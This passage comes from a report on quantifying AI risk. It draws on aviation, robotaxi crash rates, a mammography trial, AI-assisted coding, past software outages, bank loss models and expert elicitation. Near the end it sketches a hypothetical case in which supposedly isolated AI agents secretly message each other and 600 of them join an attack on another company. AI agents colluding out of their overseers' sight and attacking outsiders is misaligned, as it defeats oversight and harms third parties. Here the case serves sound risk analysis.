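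EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010) estimated how often collisions would result from this type of failure and from crews changing their vertical speed in the wrong direction when told to adjust it. For aircraft with TCAS version 7.0, the combined risk was 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, or about one collision every three years in European airspace, which was more than the tolerable rate.

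Version 7.1 addressed both problems, but the Lincoln Laboratory's risk ratio for fully compliant crews is only 0.02 percentage points lower for version 7.1 than for version 7.0. The laboratory found larger improvements for some other combinations of equipment and pilot response, so anyone who looked only at the ratio for fully compliant crews would have wrongly concluded that the update had almost no effect.

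A rough calculation shows how sensitive the ratio is to pilots' behaviour. Suppose it is 1.6% when both crews respond and 12.5% when one crew ignores its advisory, the same as if that aircraft had no TCAS. If a crew ignores its advisory in 10% of encounters, the overall ratio is 0.9 × 1.6% + 0.1 × 12.5%, or 2.7%. If crews fly the wrong way in a further 1% of encounters, and TCAS prevents nothing in those, the ratio rises to 3.7%, more than twice the 1.6% when both crews respond. Researchers can base these percentages on measurements of how pilots responded in tens of thousands of encounters recorded by radar.

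The risk ratio also doesn't account for changes in the number of encounters. If controllers let aircraft fly closer together because they expected TCAS to catch any mistake, the ratio could stay at 1.6% while collisions became more common. Under international guidance, planners should therefore ignore collision avoidance equipment when deciding how much air traffic control an area needs. Few firms have an equivalent rule for AI. If a manager cuts human checks because the AI performed well in a test, the system no longer operates under the conditions that were tested.

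A model that simulates only pairs of aircraft also gives encounters between three or more a probability of zero, however many pairs it simulates. MIT Lincoln Laboratory found from radar archives that these encounters are more frequent than originally expected, and noted that nobody had previously used encounter models to analyse the TCAS logic that handles them.

### Robotaxis and human drivers

Driverless taxis crash often enough for researchers to compare their crash rates with those of human drivers. Waymo, which runs them in several US cities, publishes its mileage, and federal rules require it to report its crashes. Its latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver and eleven types of crash. The biggest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections,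 according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Waymo has since published figures on its website for 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, which show 82% fewer crashes with injuries than the human benchmark and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths.

Waymo has an interest in these results, so an independent comparison is valuable. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same urban areas and years. It excludes freeways, where driverless Waymo cars did not operate at the time. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, a ratio of 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40).

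The hardest part of the comparison was deciding which crashes to count. Waymo had to report even trivial contacts, while more than half of human drivers' crashes are not reported to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of every reported incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have gone to the police. The table shows how much the results depend on that judgement. Its first and last rows use Teoh and colleagues' counts to make comparisons that they did not publish.

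| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Relative to human drivers' police-reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly worth reporting to the police | 25 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Clearly or possibly worth reporting | 64 | 1.28 | 0.32 |
| All crashes on public roads in the federal data | about 372 | 7.4 | 1.8 |

The last row is an unfair comparison because it includes scratches for Waymo but not for everyone else. A careless analyst could easily make this comparison and conclude that Waymo crashes 80% more often than people do. Teoh and colleagues chose the middle row, which counts doubtful cases against Waymo. Their judgements seem reasonable, since police involvement was noted in 68% of the crashes they judged clearly reportable and 16% of those they judged not reportable.

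Waymo instead raises the human injury figures to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%, which is still large enough that the choice makes little practical difference.

Other differences are harder to adjust for. The Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, so fewer people could get hurt. This is a real benefit per mile, but Teoh and colleagues point out that it could shrink or disappear if robotaxis add traffic. The human baseline also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, which is appropriate for a city that wants to know how robotaxis affect its roads. A delivery company with sober, trained drivers would need to compare robotaxis with its own crash record, and Waymo says it knows of no suitable public data even for taxi drivers.

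The results also cover only one company. Cruise, a competitor, had 41 driverless crashes that Teoh and colleagues considered at least possibly reportable, but it did not publish enough mileage data for them to calculate a crash rate. Companies can choose whether to publish their mileage, so the published rates may come from the safer companies.

### Whether the crash data can speak about deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in 50 million miles. Human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or one every 45 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would average about 1.1 fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage, with a 33% chance of none. The absence of deaths is therefore almost no evidence that Waymo prevents them. By the rule of three, Waymo would need to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that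 its rate is below the human one.

Waymo has now driven twice that distance, but it reports deaths and serious injuries together on its website. The published percentages imply about 3 such crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human benchmark rate. This is strong evidence of a reduction in deaths and serious injuries combined, with a 95% interval of about 85% to 99% if we treat the benchmark as exact.

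Whether Waymo's fatal crash rate is significantly lower than the human rate depends on how many of those three crashes were fatal. At the human rate from Teoh and colleagues, drivers would have about 6 fatal crashes in 271 million miles. If Waymo had none or one, its rate would be significantly lower, though only barely with one. If it had two or three, the 95% interval would include the human rate.

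Even the figure of 6 may be too high. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the study happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Speed limits are missing for about a quarter of the human crashes, and nobody has published mileage by speed limit, but human drivers probably have fewer fatal crashes per mile on slower streets. If the true benchmark were 3 fatal crashes, even having none in 271 million miles would barely be enough to show an improvement.

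### Losses that a crash rate leaves out

In December 2025, many Waymo cars reportedly stalled at once during a power outage in San Francisco. A car that stops in the road without a collision adds to the miles counted in crash statistics but not to the number of crashes. In March 2026, a driverless Waymo reportedly blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Delays like this rarely appear in the data Waymo must report to the federal government.

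An average rate of stalled cars would not capture the San Francisco problem either. Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis, and each is stalled for one hour in every 1,000, independently of the others. On average one car is stalled at any time, and ten or more are stalled together in only about one hour in nine million. Now add an outage that stalls 300 cars for an hour once every four years. The average rises only from 1 to about 1.009, but the worst hour now has 300 cars blocking streets. These numbers are invented, and real stalls would be less regular, but the example shows why the city's fire service would want a different statistic from the one the operator publishes.

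The cars stall together because they share software and meet the same unusual condition, which makes this a common-cause failure. A fair comparison would also need to include the delays human drivers cause in the same outage, since people slow down and get stuck when traffic lights fail.

A crash rate also counts every crash of a given type equally, whatever its consequences. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and the company stopped driverless operations that October. Teoh and colleagues write that this crash and a fatal one involving an Uber test vehicle in 2018 were enough to shut down driverless programmes. Each crash did more harm to its company than all of that company's minor crashes combined.

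### A randomised trial of breast screening

Robotaxis and human drivers differ in where, when and how they drive, and researchers can adjust for only some of these differences. The MASAI trial in Sweden avoided this problem by randomly assigning women to screening with or without AI support. Each group had more than 50,000 women, so the two should be nearly identical in age, health and everything else that affects the risk of cancer.

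In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's other group, according to Lund University, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score, which decided whether one or two radiologists would read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas for them. The trial compared two whole workflows, so its results include any effect of radiologists relying too much on the AI's marks or ignoring them. However, the totals can't be used to separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the marks.

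The main outcome was interval cancers. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, define these as breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. This is a good measure of harm because it counts cancers that the screening process as a whole missed.

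The trial assigned 105,934 women and excluded 19 from the analysis. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is about 82 cancers compared with 93, a ratio of 0.88. Counts of this size give the ratio a 95% interval of roughly 0.65 to 1.19. The trial shows that the AI workflow is non-inferior, meaning it is unlikely to be worse by more than a margin the researchers set in advance. Because that range includes 1, the trial doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers.

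Other results favour AI more clearly. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) cites earlier findings from the trial that AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44% and increased cancer detections by 29%. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, standard screening caught 73.8% of cancers, a significantly lower share than screening with AI. Specificity (the share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared) was 98.5% in both groups, so AI did not raise the rate of false alarms.

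The counts can be estimated from these figures. If 93 interval cancers were 26.2% of all cancers in the standard group, screening must have found about 262. A 29% increase gives about 338 in the AI group, so screening with AI caught about 80% of cancers (338 out of 420).

The AI group had about 76 more cancers found at screening, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would not otherwise have shown up within the trial's follow-up. Some would presumably have been found at a later screening, when treatment might have been harder, and some might never have caused harm. A longer follow-up could help separate these groups. Until then, a hospital estimating the change in losses can be much more confident about the saved reading time than about the benefit to patients.

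The new workflow also adds a way for failures to coincide. If the AI gives a tumour a low score, only one radiologist reads that mammogram, so the AI's mistake also removes a human check. The trial's results already include this effect for the ordinary mix of patients. But suppose a faulty software update lowers the scores for every mammogram in a region, and 10,000 women are screened before anyone notices. At the rate in the AI group, about 79 of them would have cancer. If the fault made the process miss an extra 20% of these, it would miss about 16 more cancers. That is more than the trial's entire difference in interval cancers, although not all 16 would appear before the next screening.

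The trial randomly assigned women to the two groups, but it did not randomize updates, scanners or hospitals. It therefore contains about 53,000 tests of the AI on individual women, but perhaps only a handful of tests of what happens when the system as a whole fails.

### Software delivery

Most firms can't run a trial on this scale, but many have detailed records of their work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses such records from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues usually review before the developer merges it into the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

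In early 2025, before the target, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 this had risen to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not have caused all of the increase, since everybody had the same target and other things also changed. He and colleagues therefore compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. Two other methods gave average increases of only about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use, but the size of the effect is still less certain than its direction.

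Quality did not seem to decline. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues describe the share of pull requests merged as essentially flat, although they report in a footnote that it fell from 91% to 85%.

A company's risk can grow even when the failure rate per change stays flat. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, so if the same share of them caused problems, the company would have about three times as many problems. Pull requests also got bigger, with the median rising from 35 to 61 lines. Risk can grow in the same way in any operation where AI makes the work cheaper and the firm responds by doing more of it. A scenario model should therefore compare total losses per month as well as losses per case.

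Human review changed even more. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Before the target, 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review. For every 100 then, there are now 310, and about 99 of those (32%) have no human review. The number of pull requests without human review thus grew roughly ninefold, while the measures of quality stayed flat.

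Automated review filled much of the gap, growing from 19% of pull requests to 84%. Whether it is an adequate replacement depends on whether the automated reviewers miss the same errors the AI tools make, which He and colleagues did not test. Their measures would pick up a bug that somebody noticed and reversed. But they acknowledge that these measures miss incidents, so the study cannot show whether severe outages became more or less common.

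Adding outages to the data would not have been enough, for two reasons. The first is that outages are rare. Suppose the company normally has two severe outages a year and AI doubles that to four. Even without AI, the company would have a 14% chance of four or more in a given year. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, the researchers would need about 11 years of data from before AI was introduced and another 11 from after. The AI tools would have changed many times by then.

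The other reason is that the preferred model removes whatever affected all developers in a given month. This makes sense when measuring output, because otherwise a busy season would look like an effect of AI. But it also removes losses that affect the whole company, which a study of system-wide risk needs to measure. If an AI-written change brings down the company's systems for two days, developers who use AI and developers who don't all lose two days of work, so comparing them shows no difference.

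### Large samples and shared failures

In all four cases, the studies measure frequent outcomes well, such as minor crashes, detected cancers and merged changes, but measure rare joint failures poorly or not at all. The large samples are misleading here, because thousands of cases that share a cause of failure don't count as thousands of independent observations.

The variance formula that Hatmi used for correlated errors makes this precise. If n cases each fail with the same probability, and the correlation between any two failures is ρ, the failure rate in the sample is only as precise as one from

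n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent cases. With a million cases and a correlation of just 0.001, that is about 1,000 cases. Collecting more hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ.

An analyst who estimates the formula's ρ from a period without a shared failure will find a correlation near zero and wrongly conclude that all million cases are independent. Data from before the San Francisco outage, for example, could have shown robotaxis stalling one at a time, with no sign that hundreds might stall together.

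Aviation analysts estimate the risk of rare near collisions from everyday encounters. A robotaxi operator could similarly record how many cars are stalled at any moment, since hours with five or ten stalled cars might give some warning of an hour with 300. This works only if the large failure has smaller versions, which may not be true of a faulty update that reaches every car at the same time.

A firm can stage such failures. It could cut off the AI vendor for an hour on a quiet afternoon and measure how long staff take to restore normal service, or simulate a city-wide loss of traffic lights and count how many cars stop. A drill doesn't measure how often the real event will happen, but it provides a figure for the size of the loss, which the field studies above lack.

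If a shared failure affects a firm's entire operation for a day, its frequency has to be estimated by counting days. A year of records then contains 365 observations, whether the firm handles a hundred cases a day or a million. If no such failure occurs in that year, the rule of three still allows for up to about three a year.

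## Loss records and incident reports as substitutes for missing data

A firm that has just bought an AI system has no record of how it fails, so Perrier suggests borrowing a distribution from a comparable process. This can be older automation, the manual work that the AI replaces, or a well-documented disaster at another company. Each choice brings in assumptions about the worst cases that the firm's early data on its own AI can do little to correct.

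### Two ways to build a lookalike

In his logistics example, Perrier adjusts the tail of a distribution based on data from older automation, which gives a mixture distribution. He uses picking times from conventional machinery to model the robots' normal operation, and experts guess the small probability ε of an extreme failure.

His other method, refitting, starts from the process without AI. Suppose its picking times T follow a Weibull distribution, which is common in reliability engineering:

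P(T ≤ t) = 1 − exp(−(t/λ)^k).

The scale λ is the time within which 63% of runs finish. The shape k determines how closely the times cluster, and a higher k means a thinner tail. At first the analyst gives the AI the same, or nearly the same, k and λ as the old process. Once the firm has recorded AI times x₁, …, xₙ, the analyst chooses the k and λ that make those times most probable by maximising the product f(x₁) × … × f(xₙ), where f is the probability density of the Weibull distribution.

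The analyst then checks whether a Weibull curve suits the data. One option is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the share of recorded times up to x and the share the fitted curve predicts. If the gap is too large, Perrier recommends a heavier-tailed distribution or a mixture.

### How a clean record removes the tail

An invented example shows how refitting handles a rare failure. Manual picking times follow a Weibull distribution with k = 2.4 and λ = 11.3. Robot picking times follow one with k = 3 and λ = 9, except that 2% of runs fail and take 300 time units. The firm doesn't know these figures and records 100 robot runs. The chance that none of them fails is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%.

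If none fails, the fitted k and λ will be close to 3 and 9. The curve will most likely pass the check, because the ordinary runs follow a Weibull distribution.

| Picking time | Manual | Robots, as fitted to 100 clean runs | Robots, true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 8 | 13.9 |
| 95% Expected Shortfall | 20 | 14 | 129 |
| Chance of a run over 30 | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 12 quadrillion | 1 in 50 |

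The robots are worse on every measure, but the fitted model makes them look better. With a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of no failures in 100 runs rises to 90%.

The check works much better once a failure has occurred. A single run of 300 among the 100 lowers the fitted k from 3 to about 1, and the curve then fits the ordinary runs badly. The largest gap between the curve and the data is about 0.24, above the limit of roughly 0.09 for a Weibull curve fitted to 100 times. This only helps if the failure is in the data, and the most important observation is lost if a worker rescues a stuck order by hand and logs the robot's run as cancelled.

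Tail adjustment handles a clean record better than refitting does, because it shrinks the tail gradually as clean runs accumulate, whereas refitting removes it at once. Suppose the experts guess that ε is 2%, and the analyst gives this guess the weight of 50 runs with one failure. After 100 clean runs, the estimate becomes 1 failure in 150 runs, or 0.67%. If failures take 300, the robots' ES is still about 52, far above the manual 20. How fast the tail shrinks depends on the weight the analyst chose for the guess.

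The analyst can't use the goodness-of-fit check to find out whether that guess was right. Adding a 2% tail changes the predicted share of runs by at most 0.02 at any point. For a curve chosen before seeing the data, the test's limit is about 1.36/√n, which is 0.136 with 100 runs and falls to 0.02 only after about 4,600 runs. By then the robots would have failed about 90 times, so it makes more sense to count and measure failures separately than to rely on a test of the whole curve.

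Both methods also assume that all the AI data come from the same system. When a vendor updates its model, the firm's existing records describe the old version, which is only similar to the new one.

### Data invented by a language model

In an appendix, Perrier sketches a method for generating data with a language model when real records are scarce. His sample prompt requests five random errors from a forecaster that is "accurate most of the time but occasionally produces large outliers". The analyst treats the answers as pseudo-observations, compares them with the lookalike distribution and refits the distribution if the gap is too large.

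The prompt already contains the analyst's belief that the forecaster makes mostly small errors and an occasional large one. A language model that follows the prompt will return errors in that pattern, which will tend to fit a distribution built on the same belief. If the real forecaster made large errors ten times as often as the analyst thinks, or never made them, the model would return the same numbers, because it has no information about that forecaster. Agreement between the numbers and the distribution is therefore no evidence that either is right.

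Asking a language model for more invented data makes the problem worse. If it invents 1,000 robot runs and 50 of them fail, the usual formula gives a failure rate between 3.6% and 6.4% with 95% confidence. With 100,000 invented runs and the same share of failures, the range narrows to between 4.9% and 5.1%, although the extra runs add no information about the robots. The range measures only how consistent the language model's answers are. Adding 100 real runs without a failure to the 1,000 invented ones lowers the estimated rate only from 5% to 4.5%.

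The language model may well have learned from maintenance reports and accident investigations, but its answer is still one opinion of unknown quality, and the analyst should count it once instead of 1,000 times. Perrier describes the language model as a "surrogate data generator or expert oracle", and only the second role seems defensible. Language models are probably more useful for suggesting kinds of failure that the analyst has overlooked, because engineers can check each suggestion against the real system.

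### What makes a good analogue

Records of real losses at least contain facts that the analyst didn't make up. How well they carry over to an AI component depends on four things:

- whether the AI could fail through the same mechanism
- whether it has similar exposure, meaning the money, equipment or people that a failure could affect
- whether a failure would spread as fast before somebody stopped it
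- whether the firm could recover by the same means.

For many failures, the loss is roughly r × t + c, where r is the loss per minute, t is the number of minutes until somebody stops the failure, and c is the cost of putting things right. An old incident may give a good estimate of t but a useless one of c, so it helps to judge each part separately. Two well-known software failures illustrate this.

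| | Knight Capital, August 2012 | CrowdStrike, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Obsolete code kept sending orders that were already complete | A faulty update crashed Windows computers |
| Exposure | One broker's own money | About 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate |
| Speed | 4 million trades in 45 minutes | 78 minutes until CrowdStrike withdrew the update |
| Recovery | The broker closed its unwanted positions at a loss | Staff repaired many computers by hand |

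### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker whose automated router sent customers' orders to stock exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, describes how the router failed. Knight had written new code that reused an on-off setting from an old function called Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked. On 1 August 2012, orders that used this setting triggered Power Peg on the server without the new code.

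Power Peg split each customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop when the order was complete. But in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that tracked completed trades, and it never retested Power Peg. So the server kept sending orders, and 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. Knight lost more than $460 million.

None of this involved AI, but the mechanism could recur in an AI agent that buys supplies. If order confirmations don't reach the agent, it may keep ordering things it has already bought. The $460 million figure reflects Knight's exposure, so the model needs a separate loss estimate for the agent. If the agent places one mistaken order a second and each costs $20 to cancel, the loss after 45 minutes is $54,000. An automatic stop after 100 unmatched orders would limit it to $2,000.

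Knight had no such stop. Its systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. For a firm with similar gaps in its monitoring, 45 minutes is a reasonable value of t to try, even if its AI has nothing in common with Knight's router. An official quoted by the SEC said brokers must ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned, and what would limit the harm.

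The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, but it probably didn't grow at a steady rate. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by over 10%. Knight probably got worse prices the more it traded, so the first minute probably cost less than the last, a difference that a model with a constant r would miss.

### CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers, and airlines, hospitals and banks all lost systems on the same morning. A firm that rents an AI model is exposed to its vendor in a similar way, because an update can change the model for every customer at once. The outage is therefore a good analogue for a common-cause failure, in which all the steps in a workflow that use one vendor fail together.

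The CrowdStrike outage is a poor guide to how long an AI failure would last. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update within 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers had to be repaired in person. An AI vendor that runs its model on its own machines can usually restore the previous version for all users at once, so recovery from a crash could be much faster.

If the updated model gives wrong answers instead of crashing, recovery could be much slower. Suppose a model that reads 10,000 invoices a day starts to misread 1% of them, and nobody notices for 30 days. The firm can go back to the old version in minutes, but it still has to find 3,000 wrong payments among 300,000, which may cost more than the outage would have. Knight's failure is closer to this case, because its router kept running and produced bad orders.

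Neither incident provides a usable probability, because people remember both for being disasters and nobody keeps a list of the uneventful updates. Suppose a vendor sends out ten updates a day and has one disaster in ten years, or one in 36,500 updates. If the risk depends on the number of updates, an AI model updated once a month would have a disaster about once every 3,000 years. If it depends on time, the model would have one every ten years. A single incident can't show which estimate is right for AI.

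### What happened when banks tried this

Banks have used borrowed loss data on a much larger scale. Under the rules in the Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2019), a bank could use its own model of operational losses to set the capital it had to hold against them. The model combined the bank's own loss records with hypothetical scenarios and with losses at other banks, which served much the same purpose as Perrier's lookalikes.

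Under the rules, the target was a loss that a bank would exceed in only one year in 1,000. Ten years of a bank's own records would have about a 1% chance of including such a year, so the result depended heavily on the borrowed data, the scenarios and the shape of the fitted tail.

The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) proposed abolishing these models. The Committee had found that the modelling approach was inherently complex and that banks' practices varied so widely that their results weren't comparable, which had eroded confidence in their capital ratios. The final reforms removed the option to use the models. *Finalising Basel III* (2017), the Committee's summary of those reforms, adds that capital requirements had not covered some banks' losses in the financial crisis, and that internal models have difficulty predicting the sources of such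 losses, which include fines for misconduct. It also warns more generally that banks have an incentive to minimise their risk estimates when these determine how much capital they need.

Of these reasons, the difficulty of predicting losses applies most directly to AI. Banks had years of loss records from activities they had carried out for decades, and they still had trouble modeling their losses. A firm with a new AI system has less data. The point about fines applies too, since a lender can't know in advance how much a court will fine it for an algorithm's biased decisions.

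The incentive problem depends on who builds the model and why. A vendor that wants to sell or a project team that needs approval has the same reason as a bank to choose a small ε. A firm that only wants to know whether to buy has less reason to fool itself.

Comparability matters most to a regulator who must rank many firms. A single firm that compares its own operation with and without AI can use the same assumptions in both cases, so some of its errors will cancel. Any error in the assumed tail of the AI component will not cancel, because that tail appears only in the case with AI. In the picking example, which option looks better depends on this tail.

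Some practitioners rejected the Committee's reasoning. *Risk.net*'s article *Discarding the AMA could become a source of op risk* reports their view that the proposal was a "tantrum-like reaction" without evidence behind it. They have a point, because a model's failure to predict the crisis doesn't show that a simpler method would have done better. The decision also covered only the capital that regulators require. Banks in the EU may still use such models to assess internally how much capital they need, according to *Background and sources*, a note on the EU rules by the law firm Ashurst. The Basel decision is therefore a strong argument against letting firms use their own AI risk models to satisfy a regulator, but a weaker one against using them to inform a purchase.

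The replacement formula multiplies a measure based on the bank's income by a factor based on its own losses over the past ten years. It would be a poor measure of AI's effect because it responds slowly. If a process loses 10 million a year for nine years and AI then doubles the loss to 20 million in the tenth, the ten-year average rises only to 11 million.

The new rules may be more useful for the data they produce. According to *Operational risk standardised approach*, a summary from the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Committee, larger banks must disclose their annual losses for each of the ten years. Firms that use AI have no general duty to publish anything similar.

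### AI incident databases

The best-known public records of AI failures are the AI Incident Database, to which volunteers submit reports, and the OECD's incident monitor. Both rely mainly on news coverage and don't record how often people use the systems involved, so an analyst can't turn their counts into rates. If reported incidents double while use grows fivefold, reported incidents per use have fallen by 60%. Robotaxis are an exception, because US rules require companies to report crashes and Waymo also publishes its mileage.

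News coverage also distorts estimates of the size of losses. Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 minor failures that cost 1,000 each and 10 severe ones that cost a million each. Journalists report 1% of the minor failures and 80% of the severe ones. The database then contains 10 minor failures and 8 severe ones, with an average loss of about 445,000, although the true average is about 11,000. An analyst who used the database to estimate the average loss would overstate it by a factor of about 41.

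Incident reports can also make the average loss look too small. A bank that loses millions to a faulty model may settle quietly with its customers, while a chatbot that insults somebody makes the news. Analysts could correct the averages by dividing the count of each kind of incident by the chance that it gets reported, but nobody knows these chances for AI.

Ecologists estimate how many animals they missed by comparing two separate counts, and the same method can be applied to incident databases. If one database lists 200 incidents, another lists 150, and 60 appear in both, the estimated total is 200 × 150 / 60, or 500. But this is only accurate if appearing in one database makes an incident no more likely to appear in the other. Since both databases draw on the news, they will share more incidents than they would by chance, and the estimate will be too low.

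Even a complete list of incidents would often not show whether the AI caused the harm. In the 2023 Cruise accident, another vehicle first threw the pedestrian into the robotaxi's path. A report that an AI system was involved in a wrong diagnosis doesn't show whether a doctor working alone would have made the same mistake. Incident reports describe only what happened with the AI in use. Aviation analysts can separate induced collisions from unresolved ones because they simulate every encounter both with and without the collision avoidance system.

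The databases are more useful as checklists. In an hour of reading about similar systems, analysts may find several failures that they left out of their scenario model. Detailed reports can also show how long a failure went unnoticed, which helps analysts estimate t.

### What a single investigated case can show

A detailed investigation could add a lot to a short database entry. Suppose a firm tests 1,000 copies of an AI agent on cybersecurity tasks and believes they can't communicate with each other. Some of them break into another company's systems. Investigators then find that the agents were exchanging messages all along and that 600 of them joined the attack.

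A scenario model that treated the agents as independent would practically rule this out. If each agent had a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking an outside company and acted independently, the chance that even ten of the 1,000 would do so is less than one in a million. But these agents can communicate, so one agent's behaviour can affect the others. Testing agents one at a time would not reveal this.

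The agents influence each other, so the whole episode counts as one observation when estimating how often such attacks occur. Although 600 out of 1,000 agents joined this attack, that does not mean an agent has a 60% chance of joining one. Calculating a rate would also require the number of comparable tests in which no attack occurred. The exposure in the example is also unusual, because the agents are working on hacking tasks, which an agent that books deliveries would not normally do.

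The timing would apply more easily to other settings. Suppose the other company notices the attack after five days, and the firm needs four more days to trace it to its own agents. An analyst at a firm with similar monitoring could try nine days as a value of t, instead of assuming somebody would notice within an hour.

A single case can also refute an assumption. An analyst who had assigned zero probability to coordination between isolated agents would have to abandon that figure after one attack involving such coordination, but couldn't estimate the correct probability from that attack alone.

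## Expert estimates of AI risk

When a firm has no records of a failure, no close analogue and no practical way to test for it, analysts have to ask people with relevant knowledge to estimate its probability. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for doing this, and the nuclear industry has long relied on it where data are scarce.

Most published work that uses expert estimates to assess AI risk concerns catastrophic misuse, such as criminals or states using AI to attack computer systems. A warehouse manager worries about different risks but must also turn opinions into an estimate of losses.

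### SaferAI's six-step method

The most detailed method comes from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divides the method into six steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cyberattacks.

The analysts first choose scenarios, each of which combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Of the 560 possible combinations, they keep those that are common, realistic and likely to change with AI, which leaves nine in the cyber study.

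They then split each scenario into factors. The expected annual loss is

A × N × P × D,

where A is the number of attackers, N the number of attempts each makes per year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and D the damage per successful attack. P is itself a product, because an attacker has to get in, move around the network and so on, and each step has a probability that depends on the previous one having succeeded.

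The third step is to set a baseline without AI, using historical data and case studies. An expert reviews every figure. To test one reviewer, SaferAI falsified three of twelve probabilities and the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a reviewer who catches only half of such errors would still catch all three one time in eight.

Suppose the baseline is 100 criminal groups that each make 50 attempts a year, with a 2% chance of success and damage of $200,000 per success. The expected loss is $20 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups by 10%, the attempts per group by 20% and the chance of success to 3%, these individually modest changes together almost double the expected loss, to $39.6 million a year.

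To estimate such changes, the analysts need some measure of what the AI can do, so in the fourth step they choose benchmarks. The cyber study uses Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which is built on 40 real software vulnerabilities. In the fifth step, they ask experts to translate benchmark results into changes in the factors. A typical question is how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if a given task were the hardest one its AI could solve.

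Experts give four numbers for each question: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. They first answer alone, then discuss their reasons as a group, then answer again. Letting experts choose their own confidence level is meant to reduce overconfidence.

In the last step, the analysts fit a distribution to each answer and run a Monte Carlo simulation. For probabilities they use the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

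p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1) for p between 0 and 1.

If an expert's best guess is 30% and they are 80% confident that the true value lies between 17% and 51%, a Beta distribution with α = 4 and β = 8 fits well. Its peak is at 30% and its mean, α/(α + β), is 33%. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the analysts use PERT, a Beta distribution stretched to run from a minimum a to a maximum b. If the most likely value is m, the mean is (a + 4m + b)/6.

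In each run, the program picks one expert at random and draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions. This keeps a pessimist's high estimates together, whereas mixing answers from different experts within a run would partly average them out.

### Nine experts on one ransomware scenario

SaferAI carried out the full procedure with human experts for only one scenario, in which a criminal group breaks into a small company, steals its data, encrypts its computers and demands a ransom. It approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert had to provide 50 sets of estimates, covering ten factors with five benchmark tasks each, and then revise them. According to SaferAI's summary, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one scenario costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks.

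The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a damage estimate has no upper limit. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder.

The mean of the combined estimate of total risk was above the 75th percentile of the simulated values. A few very high estimates can cause this. If eight experts put the annual loss at $1 million and a ninth puts it at $100 million, the mean is $12 million, which matches none of their estimates and mostly reflects the ninth.

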